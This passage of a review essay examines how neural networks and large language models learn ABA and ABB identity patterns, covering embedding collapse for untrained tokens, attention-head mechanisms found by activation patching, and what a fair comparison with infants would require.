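The changing vocabulary probably helps because a small, fixed set of syllables contains many accidental links between features. With only four A syllables, for instance, the vowel of the first syllable might happen to predict the consonant of the third. Each new syllable breaks some of these links, but copying every feature from the first syllable still works. The symmetry proof doesn't apply here because "wo" and "fe" share different phonetic features with the training syllables. The drawback is that the network gets a hundred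 rounds of practice on the pattern being tested, which no infant has had.

### Random vectors in place of one-hot codes

Geiger and colleagues attributed most of the earlier failures to the way items were represented. They represented each item as a short vector of random numbers, so that every input unit is active for every item and no weights go untrained. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) had found only partial generalization with such distributed representations, in which many units together represent each item. Geiger and colleagues trained an ordinary feedforward network on somewhat more than a thousand labelled pairs of vectors, and it then judged whether two new vectors were the same or different with near-perfect accuracy.

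This seems to contradict Kopparti and Weyde's results, but the training data were very different. Only eight pairs of identical three-digit binary strings exist, so Kopparti and Weyde's network had about six such examples to learn from. Geiger and colleagues' network received new vectors in every example. They also searched widely for good settings and reported the best. The weights Geiger and colleagues give for computing equality with an ordinary network are the same +1 and −1 weights that Kopparti and Weyde used as defaults. Both kinds of network can represent the comparison, and the disagreement is about when they learn it through training.

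For ABA, they trained an LSTM on positive examples only. It saw all 380 ABA sequences that twenty items can form (20 × 19), many times over. They also changed the output layer, because training a standard one lowers the probability of every word that never occurs. This network instead predicted a vector and was trained to minimize the squared distance between that vector and the vector of the next item. The prediction then counted as whichever item in the whole vocabulary, old or new, had the nearest vector.

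The network learned the training sequences quickly but needed tens of thousands of training examples before it did well on new items. Two premises of the symmetry argument do not hold for this network. Exchanging units cannot swap two items' random vectors without changing the other vectors, and the output has no separate weights for each item that training could lower.

The result is less surprising because the best networks used only two numbers per item. In two dimensions, any new vector is a weighted sum of two old ones that don't lie on the same line, so a new item adds no direction that training hasn't covered, whereas a new one-hot word always does. The network had to learn to copy two numbers, and the numbers for new items would mostly have fallen among those it was trained on.

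The test was also easier than it sounds. The researchers gave the network a new first item, x, and accepted any other item followed by x as correct. The network could choose a familiar item for the middle, so it never had to handle two new items at once, as it would with "wo fe wo".

Geiger and colleagues also pretrained the vectors on properties of the items, comparable to "is it blue?", which made the same-or-different task faster to learn but did not help with ABA. Pretraining on equality had a much larger effect on a harder task, deciding whether two pairs are of the same kind, matched or mismatched. A network that had learned only simple equality did better than chance on this task without further training and became nearly perfect within two thousand examples, while networks trained from scratch needed more than twenty thousand. However, the researchers decided by hand how to apply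 the equality network three times, so the network did not learn that the task consisted of comparisons. They did not test whether pretraining on equality helps with ABA.

### Sharing weights across words

In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers kept one-hot codes and changed the weights. Image-recognition networks often use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every place in an image. A network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Mitchell and Bowers treated words as if they were places in an image.

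For each word, their network takes three inputs, which indicate whether the word occurs in the first, second and third positions. In "wo fe wo", the inputs for "wo" are (1, 0, 1) and those for "fe" are (0, 1, 0). A filter with the weights (1, 0, 1) would give "wo" a score of 2 and "fe" a score of 0. In "wo fe fe", both words would score 1. The network then takes the highest score, which is 2 for ABA and 1 for ABB, regardless of which word produced it.

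They trained this network on labelled ABA and ABB sentences from the 1999 experiment and tested it on the four sentences with new syllables. It averaged 100% over a hundred runs, compared with 45% for a network without shared weights. The new syllables had no input features in common with the old ones but used the same weights, so training on "ga" also trained the network for "wo". The proof fails because exchanging "wo" and "fe" in third position alone now changes the pattern of ones and zeros that the filter receives for each word.

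This contradicts an assumption that both sides had made since 1999, that networks generalize only when new items share features with old ones. But it is weaker evidence against Marcus than it may seem, because the (1, 0, 1) filter responds to any item that appears in the first and third positions, whatever the item is. Mitchell and Bowers describe shared weights and rules with variables as two ways of achieving the same symmetry. Their network also needed labelled sentences of both patterns, and nothing in that training would have taught it to reject "wo wo wo". A (1, 0, 1) filter gives "wo wo wo" a score of 2, the same as an ABA sentence.

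### Transformers and new symbols

Transformers share weights without any special design. They represent each token with an embedding that is the same at every position, apart from added information about where the token is. Their attention layers use the same weights to score the current token against each earlier one, then combine information from the earlier tokens in proportion to the scores. If training sets those weights suitably, any token will get a high score with an earlier occurrence of itself.

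Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, worked out when such a network can tell ABA from ABB in symbols it has never seen. The network only has to output a label, so it needs to compare symbols but not copy them. In their theory, training changes only the last layer, and the network in effect classifies a new sentence by its similarity to each training sentence. They assume that renaming symbols the same way in every sentence leaves these similarities unchanged. "Wo fe wo" is then equally similar to every ABA sentence with which it shares no symbols, and equally similar, at a different level, to every such ABB sentence. As long as the patterns are distinguishable, the network can learn the right labels.

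Errors come from training sentences that happen to share symbols, which Guan and Bradic call collisions. "Ga ti ga" and "ga na na" resemble each other because of "ga", which has nothing to do with the pattern. If each sentence uses two symbols drawn at random from m, the probability that two sentences share at least one is

1 − (m − 2)(m − 3) / (m(m − 1))

which is 46% for eight symbols and 4% for a hundred. Earlier theory had measured only how varied the symbols were, but the arrangement of the collisions matters too. If the ABA and ABB sentences both use every A with every B, half or more of the sentences may collide and the effects can still cancel, because each sentence shares its first symbol with as many sentences of the other pattern as its second.

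In their simulations, plain one-layer transformers could classify sequences of new symbols, but only after training on many examples. But an appendix, which lists two-layer networks, describes plain transformers as failing across a wide range of sizes and training sets.

Guan and Bradic then built a comparison into the attention scores by adding a term that directly multiplies the two tokens' input vectors. Accuracy on new symbols rose within the first few training examples. A different addition, which passes the attended token's vector straight to the output, mattered more when the network had to produce the majority symbol in sequences such as ABA. The result matches Weyde and Kopparti's. Comparing and copying are different abilities, and a network may need help with each.

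### Why untrained tokens become alike

A language model has to produce tokens as well as classify them. A further obstacle is that the vectors of tokens that never appear in training become nearly identical to one another as training proceeds (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026, *To See the Unseen*).

The cause is the same training step that lowers the score of a word that never occurs. With weight decay of strength λ, it changes an untrained token's output vector, v, as follows:

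new v = (1 − ηλ) × old v − ηph

where η is the size of the step, h stands for the hidden activations and p is the probability the model gave that token. Subtracting the equation for "fe" from the one for "wo" gives the change in the difference between them:

new difference = (1 − ηλ) × old difference − η(p_wo − p_fe)h

Once the model fits its training text, both probabilities are close to zero, so the last term is too. The difference then shrinks by the same proportion at every step. If ηλ were 0.01, less than 1% of it would remain after 500 steps. Lazić and colleagues prove that the two vectors move closer whenever r²p is smaller than λ, where r is the maximum length of h and p is the larger of the two probabilities. Many modern models rescale h to a standard size, which keeps r bounded.

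They also found that the vectors became similar without any weight decay, a case the proof does not cover. This is probably because untrained tokens all receive nearly the same update. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. If training adds (−5, −5) to both, they become (−4, −5) and (−5, −4), which point in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity is now 0.98, where 1 means the same direction.

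Many transformers use one table for both input and output vectors. This breaks a premise of the symmetry argument, because exchanging the output vectors for "wo" and "fe" also exchanges their input vectors. Sharing the table should help the model copy, but when the output vectors collapse, the input vectors collapse too, and the model receives almost the same numbers for "wo fe wo", "wo fe fe" and "wo wo wo".

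Google deliberately left 99 tokens unused in its Gemma 3 models. Lazić and colleagues examined four sizes of these models, from one billion to 27 billion weights. In the smallest, the average cosine similarity between the unused tokens was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, it was 0.24, compared with 0.01. They then trained the one-billion-weight model further on logic problems. It reached 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were letters or adjectives, and in about 5,000 when they were unused tokens.

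### Preventing the collapse

To find out what helps, they trained small transformers from scratch on problems such as "If A then B. Facts: A. Query: B?", with a written-out chain of reasoning. The symbols came from a set of 150 to 9,600 tokens, and another hundred tokens appeared only in the test.

The standard model failed when even one symbol was untrained. It either left the symbol out of its reasoning or replaced it with a familiar one. Lazić and colleagues added copy attention, which adds the input vectors of the tokens the model attends to directly to the vector that determines the output. With this change, a model trained on 9,600 symbols could handle one untrained symbol. Models trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols could do so early in training but later lost the ability. When every symbol was untrained, copy attention failed regardless of the number of training symbols, at least partly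 because the model could hardly tell the untrained symbols apart.

Two other changes overcame this. One froze the token vectors at their random starting values, which are nearly at right angles to each other. The other replaced all the vectors with new random values every hundred steps, which worked if the training symbols were varied enough or the model had copy attention. Neither is a good solution for a general language model. In small models trained on web text, freezing the vectors made next-word prediction considerably worse, since a model normally stores much of its information about a word in that word's vector.

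### New combinations of trained tokens

Lazić and colleagues also trained models on symbols spelled out as strings of letters, with each of the 26 letters as a token. The models did well on new strings of the lengths they had trained on. A model of this kind can therefore handle "qev" without having seen it, but a symbol that is a single untrained token is much harder and can make the model fail.

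A network that completes ABA sequences made of new combinations of trained tokens, but fails on untrained tokens, may still have learned the identity rule, because the failure may come from its input. A colour-blind person who cannot follow an ABA pattern of red and green lights may still understand the pattern. Similarly, if a network receives "wo" and "fe" as nearly the same vector, it is comparing them correctly when it finds a match. Keeping the vectors distinct restored generalization to untrained tokens in Lazić and colleagues' models, which supports this explanation. The evidence isn't decisive, because they kept the vectors distinct throughout training, which also changed what the rest of the network learned. A better test would be to give the untrained tokens new random vectors after training and leave every other weight unchanged.

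The objection is that an identity rule applies to any item, and this network's rule does not. The comparison with colour-blindness also explains only some of the failures. When only one symbol was untrained, there was no other untrained symbol to confuse it with, yet the standard model still did not produce it. The model had learned never to output that symbol, and this overrode whatever it had learned about copying.

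The network is best described as having learned an identity rule with a limited range. It succeeds on new combinations of items that never appeared in the pattern during training, so it did not memorize the pattern separately for each item. It fails on untrained tokens, which shows that the rule depends on vectors that training has kept distinct and on outputs that training has not suppressed. Success on new items, the test that infants faced in 1999, is enough to show that a learner has gone beyond its examples.

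The models in the letter experiment had learned less than this imagined network. Their accuracy fell when a symbol was one letter longer than any in training, and models trained on symbols of up to two or three letters often shortened the new symbol to a length they had been trained on. Collapsed vectors cannot explain these errors, because every letter was a trained token. The models had learned to copy symbols of certain lengths rather than any symbol that came before.

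## Learning from the prompt: how language models complete ABA patterns

Until large language models appeared, a network that completed ABA sequences had first trained on ABA sequences or something close to them. A language model needs only a prompt. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how one such model does it. The model was Llama-3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights that anyone can download and inspect. Each prompt contained two complete examples of ABA or ABB and the first two items of a third, with carets between the items. One prompt was:

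```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The right continuation is "ks". Across 2,000 prompts of this kind, the model continued correctly 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and never reused a token across examples in the same prompt. The model therefore could not complete the pattern by relying on which tokens usually occur together. "Ks" is new to this prompt, but it appeared in the model's pretraining data.

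### One prompt, step by step

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token in the prompt, and each layer adds to these vectors. Attention heads are the parts that move information from one token to another. Llama-3.1 70B has 64 of them in each of its 80 layers.

For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It scores each token up to and including the current one by multiplying that token's key by the current token's query. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted sum of the values. Because keys determine which tokens the head draws on and values determine what it takes from them, a head can select a token for its identity and then copy something else about it, such as its position.

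According to Yang and colleagues, heads in the early layers, which they call symbol abstraction heads, do this at the third item of each complete example. In "iac ^ ilege ^ iac", the query from the last "iac" matches the key from the first one. Suppose the score for that pair is 5, and the score for each of the other four available tokens is 0. The first "iac" then gets a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97%. Its value mostly indicates that the token came first in its example and contains almost nothing about "iac" itself. The third item's vector now includes a mark that means "same as the first item", which Yang and colleagues call the variable A. In an ABB example, the same heads would attend to the second item, and the mark would be B.

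Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers operate at the final caret, where the model has to predict the next token. They copy the marks from the third items of the two complete examples. Both marks are A, so the vector at the final caret now carries the prediction that an A comes next, without specifying which token that is.

Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the item in the unfinished example that has the predicted role. Their query contains this role and matches the item's key. For ABA, the item is the first one, "ks". The heads copy its value, the identity of the token, which makes "ks" the most probable continuation.

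The symbolic induction head is named after the ordinary induction head, which researchers had found in transformers some years earlier. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Such copying does not help here, because the only tokens that recur from one example to the next are the separators. Yang and colleagues found almost no relation between how strongly a head behaved as an ordinary induction head and how strongly it behaved as a symbolic one (correlation 0.11).

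"A" in effect points to a position in the example. Yang and colleagues tested this for the symbolic induction heads with the four-item patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC, because ABA and ABB can't separate an item's position from the role of the item before it. The heads' queries and keys correlated more strongly with position (0.63 and 0.73) than with the previous item's role (0.33 and 0.29).

### Testing the proposed mechanism

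The main evidence comes from activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, then reruns it on one of them with a single attention head's output replaced by that head's output from the other prompt. If the answer changes, the head carries information that affects the answer. By choosing the prompts carefully, the experimenter can determine what kind of information it is.

| Prompt | Complete examples | Unfinished example | Right answer |
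| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (ABA) | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Other rule (ABB) | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Other token (ABA) | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

The original and the ABB prompt follow different rules but have the same answer, "ks". A head that carries the literal token has the same output in both, so patching it from the ABB prompt into the original should change nothing. Patching a head that carries the role should change A to B, so the model should pick the second item, "ixe". The prompt in the last row follows the same rule as the original but has a different answer, so patching from it should change the model's answer only at heads that carry the literal token.

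Yang and colleagues measured how far each patch moved the model from "ks" towards "ixe". If "ixe" scored 5 points below "ks" before the patch and 1 point above it afterwards, the effect would be 6. Patches from the ABB prompt had an effect at the third items of the complete examples in early layers and at the final caret in middle layers. Patches from the prompt with the other token had an effect at the final caret in later layers. The proposed mechanism requires this order. A small minority of the heads accounted for these effects.

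These heads' attention weights also fitted their proposed roles. Symbol abstraction heads attended to the first item in ABA examples and the second in ABB examples. Symbolic induction heads attended to the third items, and retrieval heads to the item that the model was about to repeat. For the abstraction and induction heads, the pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first.

Patching shows that a head can change the answer, but the model might be able to reach the same answer without that head. Yang and colleagues therefore switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest patching effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off random heads, or the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the model's heads to get the same drop.

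This method, called ablation, cannot show that the heads are specific to identity rules. The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (a correlation of 0.86). A function vector is a pattern of activity that represents the task a prompt sets, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding it to a model's activity on a different prompt can make the model do that task. Some of these heads probably help with many kinds of in-context learning.

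Yang and colleagues also tested whether the heads mark a token's role in the same way for all tokens. They trained a simple classifier to tell ABA from ABB using only the output of the symbol abstraction heads, then tested it on prompts made of entirely different tokens. It was right 98.6% of the time, and a classifier using the output of the symbolic induction heads was right 98.1% of the time. The information about role therefore carries over to other tokens, but the outputs also contained some information about the particular tokens, most clearly in the symbol abstraction heads.

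### Other models

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching analysis on twelve more models. With ten examples in the prompt, all the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models completed the patterns almost perfectly and had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, did poorly. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may emerge only above a certain model size or amount of training data. Model size alone is unlikely to explain why some models succeed and others fail, because the largest GPT-2 failed with 1.5 billion weights, while the smallest Gemma-2 succeeded with about 2 billion.

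They also found the three stages when Llama-3.1 70B completed letter puzzles, such as changing the last letter of "i j k" to its successor, and word analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. But the tasks did not always rely on the same heads. The heads that mattered most as symbolic induction heads for synonyms tended to matter least for antonyms (a correlation of −0.63). These tasks also require more than retrieving an earlier item. In the letter puzzles, the model seems to retrieve a letter and then change it in later layers.

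### What the examples in the prompt contribute

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) examined how the mechanism changed as the number of examples grew. Gemma 2-2B completed ABA correctly 17% of the time after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. The important attention heads stayed largely the same, but their effects became up to eight times larger, and no stage of the mechanism switched on suddenly.

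Wessel then copied the outputs of these heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. A prompt with no examples contains only two tokens and their carets, so nothing in it shows which rule to follow.

| Prompt given to Gemma 2-2B | ABA | ABB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 1% | 8% |
| No examples, head outputs copied in | 56% | 73% |
| One example | 17% | 57% |
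| One example, head outputs copied in | 88% | 93% |

Wessel gave the model the same two tokens each time, with no examples, and replaced the outputs of only 16 of its 208 attention heads with outputs copied from another prompt. The model predicted the first token when the copied outputs came from an ABA prompt and the second when they came from an ABB prompt.

These prompts shared tokens with the ones that supplied the outputs, so copying the retrieval heads may have copied the answer itself. Copying the retrieval heads alone raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 67% after one example. A cleaner test copied only the symbolic induction heads, from prompts with completely different tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on ABA to 83% after one example, the same as copying from prompts with the same tokens. Using different tokens gave about two-thirds of the benefit in Gemma 2-2B and about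 half in Qwen 3-4B. The rule therefore depends on the tokens more in some models than in others.

Wessel also averaged the output of the important heads over many ten-example prompts to get a function vector for each rule. When she added the ABA vector to prompts with no examples, accuracy rose from 1% to 86%. When she also switched off the retrieval heads, accuracy was only 13%, presumably because the model had the rule but couldn't find the token to repeat.

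On this evidence, the model "learns" from the prompt largely by selecting something it can already do. Its weights contain a way to repeat the first item and a way to repeat the second, and the examples determine which one dominates. This resembles Frank and Tenenbaum's models of infants, which start with a fixed set of rules and use examples to choose among them. Gemma's 17% after one example apparently arises because a single example produces too weak a signal. The example contains enough information, since a learner who knew that the rule was either ABA or ABB could choose correctly from it.

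ABA was also harder than ABB for the smaller models. Qwen 3-4B scored 27% on ABA and 55% on ABB after one example, and Gemma scored lower on ABA too. The infants in Kovács's puppet experiments likewise found an adjacent repeat easier, though the models may do better on ABB simply because they tend to repeat the most recent item.

### Models trained only on ABA and ABB

Studying a pretrained model cannot show why it developed these heads, because nobody controlled its training data. Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained small transformers from scratch, only on this task, in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Each prompt had one complete example and the first two items of another, such as "wo fe wo ba po", and the model learned to predict the sixth token, here "ba". Half the prompts followed ABA and half ABB. Most of the models had about 90 million weights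 and used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2.

The trained models had symbol abstraction heads, which marked the third item according to which earlier item it matched. They did not have symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the vector at the last position held the two items of the unfinished example in separate parts, one for each role. Later layers rotated this vector by an amount that depended on the rule, which moved the right item into the part that determines the output. Li and Webb suspect that the other two kinds of head develop only when a model has to handle more rules and more uncertainty about which one applies. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) also found that a transformer with only two layers could learn to complete abstract templates.

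### The flip rate

To measure whether a model represents the rule separately from the tokens, Li and Webb swapped one rule for the other inside the model. They recorded the vector at the third item for 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens, and averaged each set. Anything specific to particular tokens is the same in both averages, so the difference between them reflects only the rule. For a new ABA prompt, they then changed the vector z at the third item in every layer:

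new z = z − ABA average + ABB average

For "wo fe wo ba po", a model that uses a general representation of the rule should now answer "po" instead of "ba". The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the answer changes to the one the other rule requires. Li and Webb measured it when a model first reached 95% accuracy on the task, so a model that nearly always answers correctly can still have a low flip rate.

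The flip rate rose with vocabulary size, from 0% with 50 tokens to 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. This may be because models with small vocabularies saw each example more often. With 50 tokens, there are 50 × 49 ABA examples and as many ABB examples, or 4,900 in total. Li and Webb trained these models on two million prompts, so each example came up about 400 times.

| Vocabulary | Possible examples | Average appearances in training | Flip rate |
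| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | near 100% |
| 10,000 | about 200 million | 0.01 | near 100% |

A model with the smallest vocabulary could memorise which examples go with which answer. With 10,000 tokens, it would rarely see the same example twice, so it would have to compare the items. Similarly, the infants could learn either a rule or a list of sentences, and Yang's program learned rules once lists became too long.

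Li and Webb then kept the vocabulary at 100 tokens and raised the number of rules from two to ten. The flip rate rose from 5% to 95%. But the ten rules were five-item patterns such as ABABA and ABCBA, so the examples also became longer, and far more of them were possible. The experiment does not separate the effect of more rules from that of more varied examples.

They also varied the number of training prompts, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The flip rate was near 0% with 200 prompts and 100% with 100,000 or more. But 200 prompts of four different tokens each can contain at most 800 different tokens, so at least 92% of the vocabulary never appeared in training. The models trained on 200 prompts failed altogether on new prompts, perhaps largely because they had never been trained on most of the tokens.

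The last variable was role bias, the share of tokens that occurred in only one role during training. If "wo" only ever appears as an A, a model can identify the rule as ABA from "wo" in third position, without comparing it with other tokens. The flip rate fell from 98% with no such tokens to near 0% when every token had a fixed role. The 98% seems inconsistent with the 5% that Li and Webb report for 100 tokens, since an appendix gives the same vocabulary for both experiments. They may come from different points in training.

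Li and Webb tested whether models depended on these associations by reversing the tokens' roles, so that those that had always been A became B. The models failed with 100 tokens and complete bias, but with a larger vocabulary they succeeded at every level of bias, even though relying on the associations would have worked perfectly during training. Learning thousands of separate facts about tokens is presumably slower than learning to compare two items.

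### Whether the test tokens were new

The "fresh tokens" in Li and Webb's test prompts were new draws from the training vocabulary. With two million prompts and 10,000 tokens, each token appeared in about 800 training prompts. The models therefore generalized to new combinations of familiar tokens. They were not tested on untrained tokens, which cause ordinary transformers to fail. Yang and colleagues' random tokens also came from their models' pretraining vocabulary.

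The tests are still demanding in one respect, because with 10,000 tokens almost every test example paired items that the model had never seen together. The model answered correctly, which Kopparti and Weyde's networks could not do reliably even after training on 95% of the data.

### The late switch, and networks without attention

Models with 50 or 100 tokens had low flip rates at first, but the rates rose sharply when Li and Webb continued training long after the models had become accurate. Researchers call this kind of delay grokking. In grokking, a network first fits its training data with a narrow solution and much later, often abruptly, moves to a general one.

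Network size affected the delay. With 50 tokens, the standard model had a flip rate of 0% when it became accurate, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A model with two layers and about half a million weights took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was 96% as soon as it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small model is too small to learn the narrow solution. The larger network was therefore slower to adopt the general rule on this task, although larger pretrained models have generally done better on it.

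They then tested which parts of the transformer mattered. One altered model had separate weights for each position in the layers between the attention layers. Another used the same numbers for queries, keys and values. A third scored pairs of tokens with a small learned network instead of multiplication. With 10,000 tokens, the flip rate stayed at 100% for the first two models and was about 90% for the third. A multilayer perceptron, a feedforward network without attention, also reached 100% in all five runs but needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

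Li and Webb's experiments do not fully support their conclusion that varied data, and not the design of the transformer, drives the development of symbolic mechanisms. All their networks, including the perceptron, represented a token by the same learned vector in every position and used the same table of vectors for input and output. In the networks that Tupper and Shahriari's proof covers, nothing connects "wo" in first position to "wo" in third. Li and Webb's networks had that connection built in. The experiments do show that a network with this connection can learn the rest of the task without attention.

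The flip test is also less specific for the perceptron. In a transformer, Li and Webb changed the vector at a single token. A perceptron has no separate vector for each token, so they changed the activity of the whole layer. A flip shows that the perceptron has a general representation of the rule somewhere, but not that it works out the rule by marking the third item. Li and Webb leave its method open.

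### Is the mechanism symbolic?

Yang and colleagues call the mechanism symbolic because the model represents a role the same way whatever token fills it, and uses the role as a pointer to find a token stored elsewhere. Both properties are standard features of variables in a computer program. Marcus had said in 1999 that a network would need something like variables to do what the infants did.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose an account of what it means for a network to carry out a program. They pair each variable in the program with some part of the network's activity. The network implements the program if changing a variable in the program and making the matching change in the network always lead to the same result. For this task, a simple program would first set a variable to A or B, depending on which earlier item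 the third one matches, and then output the item in that role.

Patching and flipping are tests of this kind. When Li and Webb change the rule variable, the model gives the other rule's answer every time, as the program would. The mapping between network and program must not be too contrived, though, because if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical system implements almost any program, as philosophers have long pointed out. Li and Webb change the variable by subtraction and addition, and Yang and colleagues replace the outputs of whole heads, so neither result depends on an elaborate mapping.

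A sceptic could still think that "variable" is too strong a term. The rule in these experiments usually has two possible values, so a switch between "repeat the first item" and "repeat the second" would pass most of the tests. Variables in a program can take part in rules that the programmer never anticipated. The ten five-item rules and the letter puzzles partly answer this objection, but the model in the ten-rule experiment was trained on all ten.

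The mechanism appears to be only approximate. The heads' outputs contain traces of specific tokens, and in Gemma and Qwen the rule transferred only partly between prompts with different tokens. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues said that the model more likely implements an approximate version of the three stages. In the later version, they call this an open question. They note that people are not perfectly abstract either, since the content of an argument affects how well people judge its logic. The approximation also seems to matter to performance. When Llama-3.1 70B answered wrongly, the outputs of its symbolic induction heads followed the roles less closely (a correlation of 0.49) than when it answered correctly (0.63).

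Geiger and colleagues discuss how to describe such errors. If a network nearly always behaves like a simple program, we could say either that it implements that program and occasionally misrepresents its input, or that it implements a slightly different program that includes the errors. The first description is often more useful for prediction, but the data alone don't require it.

### Where the rule came from

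In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), Marcus described himself as a long-standing advocate of "hybrid models", which combine neural networks with explicit symbol manipulation. He has never held that neural networks cannot represent rules. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun answered an earlier argument of his in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (Noema, 2022). They argued that a network can learn symbol manipulation from examples, so nobody needs to build it in.

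Yang and colleagues' results count against the view, which they attribute to Marcus among others, that a network must start with symbolic machinery. But the results also suggest that networks succeed at this task only by developing something like the variables that Marcus said were necessary. The GPT-2 models, which lacked symbol abstraction heads, could not do the task.

Marcus's side can also argue from the transformer's design. Its engineers built it to compare any two tokens and to separate what an attention head matches from what it copies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these features may have helped. Li and Webb's altered networks show that a network can do this task without them, but only with a shared vector for each token and a great deal of training.

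In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) distinguish the problem a mind has to solve from the process it uses to solve it. They argue that symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem, while the process may be a neural network that approximates those systems without containing them. On this view, rule-following behaviour is no longer good evidence that the process uses symbols, because neural networks now show the same behaviour. They add that these networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, all of which people produce using symbolic systems.

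Webb is an author of all three papers, on the heads in Llama, the models trained from scratch and the role of symbols. The papers do not contradict one another, but they emphasise different things. The first presents the heads as a form of symbol processing, while the last calls for new kinds of evidence, including studies of networks' internal mechanisms, before anyone concludes that human thought works by processing symbols.

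A network trained on data generated by a rule may only have absorbed the rule from the data. Marcus made a similar objection in 1999 to Seidenberg and Elman's network, whose teacher had to apply the rule to give feedback. The objection fits Li and Webb's models well, because the program that wrote their training prompts applied ABA or ABB every time, and the models practised the same task they were tested on, up to millions of times. Li and Webb's results show what kind of practice leads to a general rule, but not that a network would learn one without such practice.

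Every learner of a rule from examples depends on a source that follows the rule, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. The infants in the 1999 study heard sentences that a researcher had constructed from a pattern. Learners differ in how much help they get, and pretraining provides an intermediate amount. Nobody trained Llama to complete "ks ^ ixe ^", but ordinary text contains many lists, tables and pieces of code in which an early pattern predicts what comes later. Griffiths and colleagues describe this as a form of meta-learning, in which practice on many learning problems makes a network better at learning new ones.

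Researchers could test this explanation by removing such passages from the training text and training a new model. If the new model could not complete ABA patterns, the original model's ability would have come from practice at finding patterns in context. If it still could, the ability would have to come from more general features of language or from the network's design.

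## Matching infants: what a fair comparison requires

Llama-3.1 70B completed ABA and ABB patterns correctly 95% of the time after two examples, while the 839 infants in ManyBabies 3 showed no sign of telling such patterns apart. We can't conclude from this that language models have overtaken infants at this task, because the model and the infants had very different histories and were doing different things. The claim that a model matches infants has no clear meaning until we say what has to be the same.

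### Five conditions

A comparison can be fair or unfair in at least five ways.

| Condition | Infants in 1999 | Llama-3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior experience | About 0.7 to 7 million words heard | Trillions of words of text |
| Exposure to the pattern | 48 sentences (144 syllables) | Two examples and the start of a third (8 items) |
| Test items | Absent from familiarization, though similar sounds were probably familiar from home | Absent from the examples, but present in pretraining |
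| Feedback | None | None in the prompt |
| Measure | Seconds of looking while a whole sentence repeats | Probability of the next token |

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear 100,000 to a million words a month. Even at the top of that range, a seven-month-old has heard about 7 million words, so a model trained on one trillion words has had roughly 140,000 times as much prior experience with language.

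Llama therefore falls far short of the first condition. It meets the conditions on test items and feedback fairly well, and it succeeds with less exposure to the pattern than the infants had.

Even with equal word counts, a child and a language model may learn very different amounts from the next 48 sentences. Frank fitted a model of vocabulary growth to 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, with an exponent for how quickly learning speeds up. An exponent of 1 means that doubling a child's age doubles the odds that the child says a given word. The estimates for children ran from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6 doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had exponents of about 1. The child data are parents' reports of words spoken, so part of the acceleration is children getting better at talking.

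The form of the input also matters, because a text model receives "wo" as a ready-made unit that is identical every time. Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, leaves such models out of a review of infant speech learning because nobody has explained how infants would derive such units from sound, or shown that they use them. *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) similarly points out that infants have to find repetition in continuous speech, which is much messier than a string of characters. The 1999 syllables were synthetic and exactly repeated, so the text model's advantage is smaller for the ABA task than for ordinary language.

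The way learning is measured is the hardest condition to match between infants and models. Cognitive scientists separate competence, what a learner is capable of, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Firestone's argument that comparisons of people with machines should respect this distinction, and Lampinen's observation that people often get instructions and practice while models get neither. With infants, the comparison could instead favor the model, because an experimenter can tell a chat model to continue the pattern but cannot instruct a baby. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that researchers readily doubt that a model's success shows competence but seldom consider that its failure might hide competence, although they do both with people.

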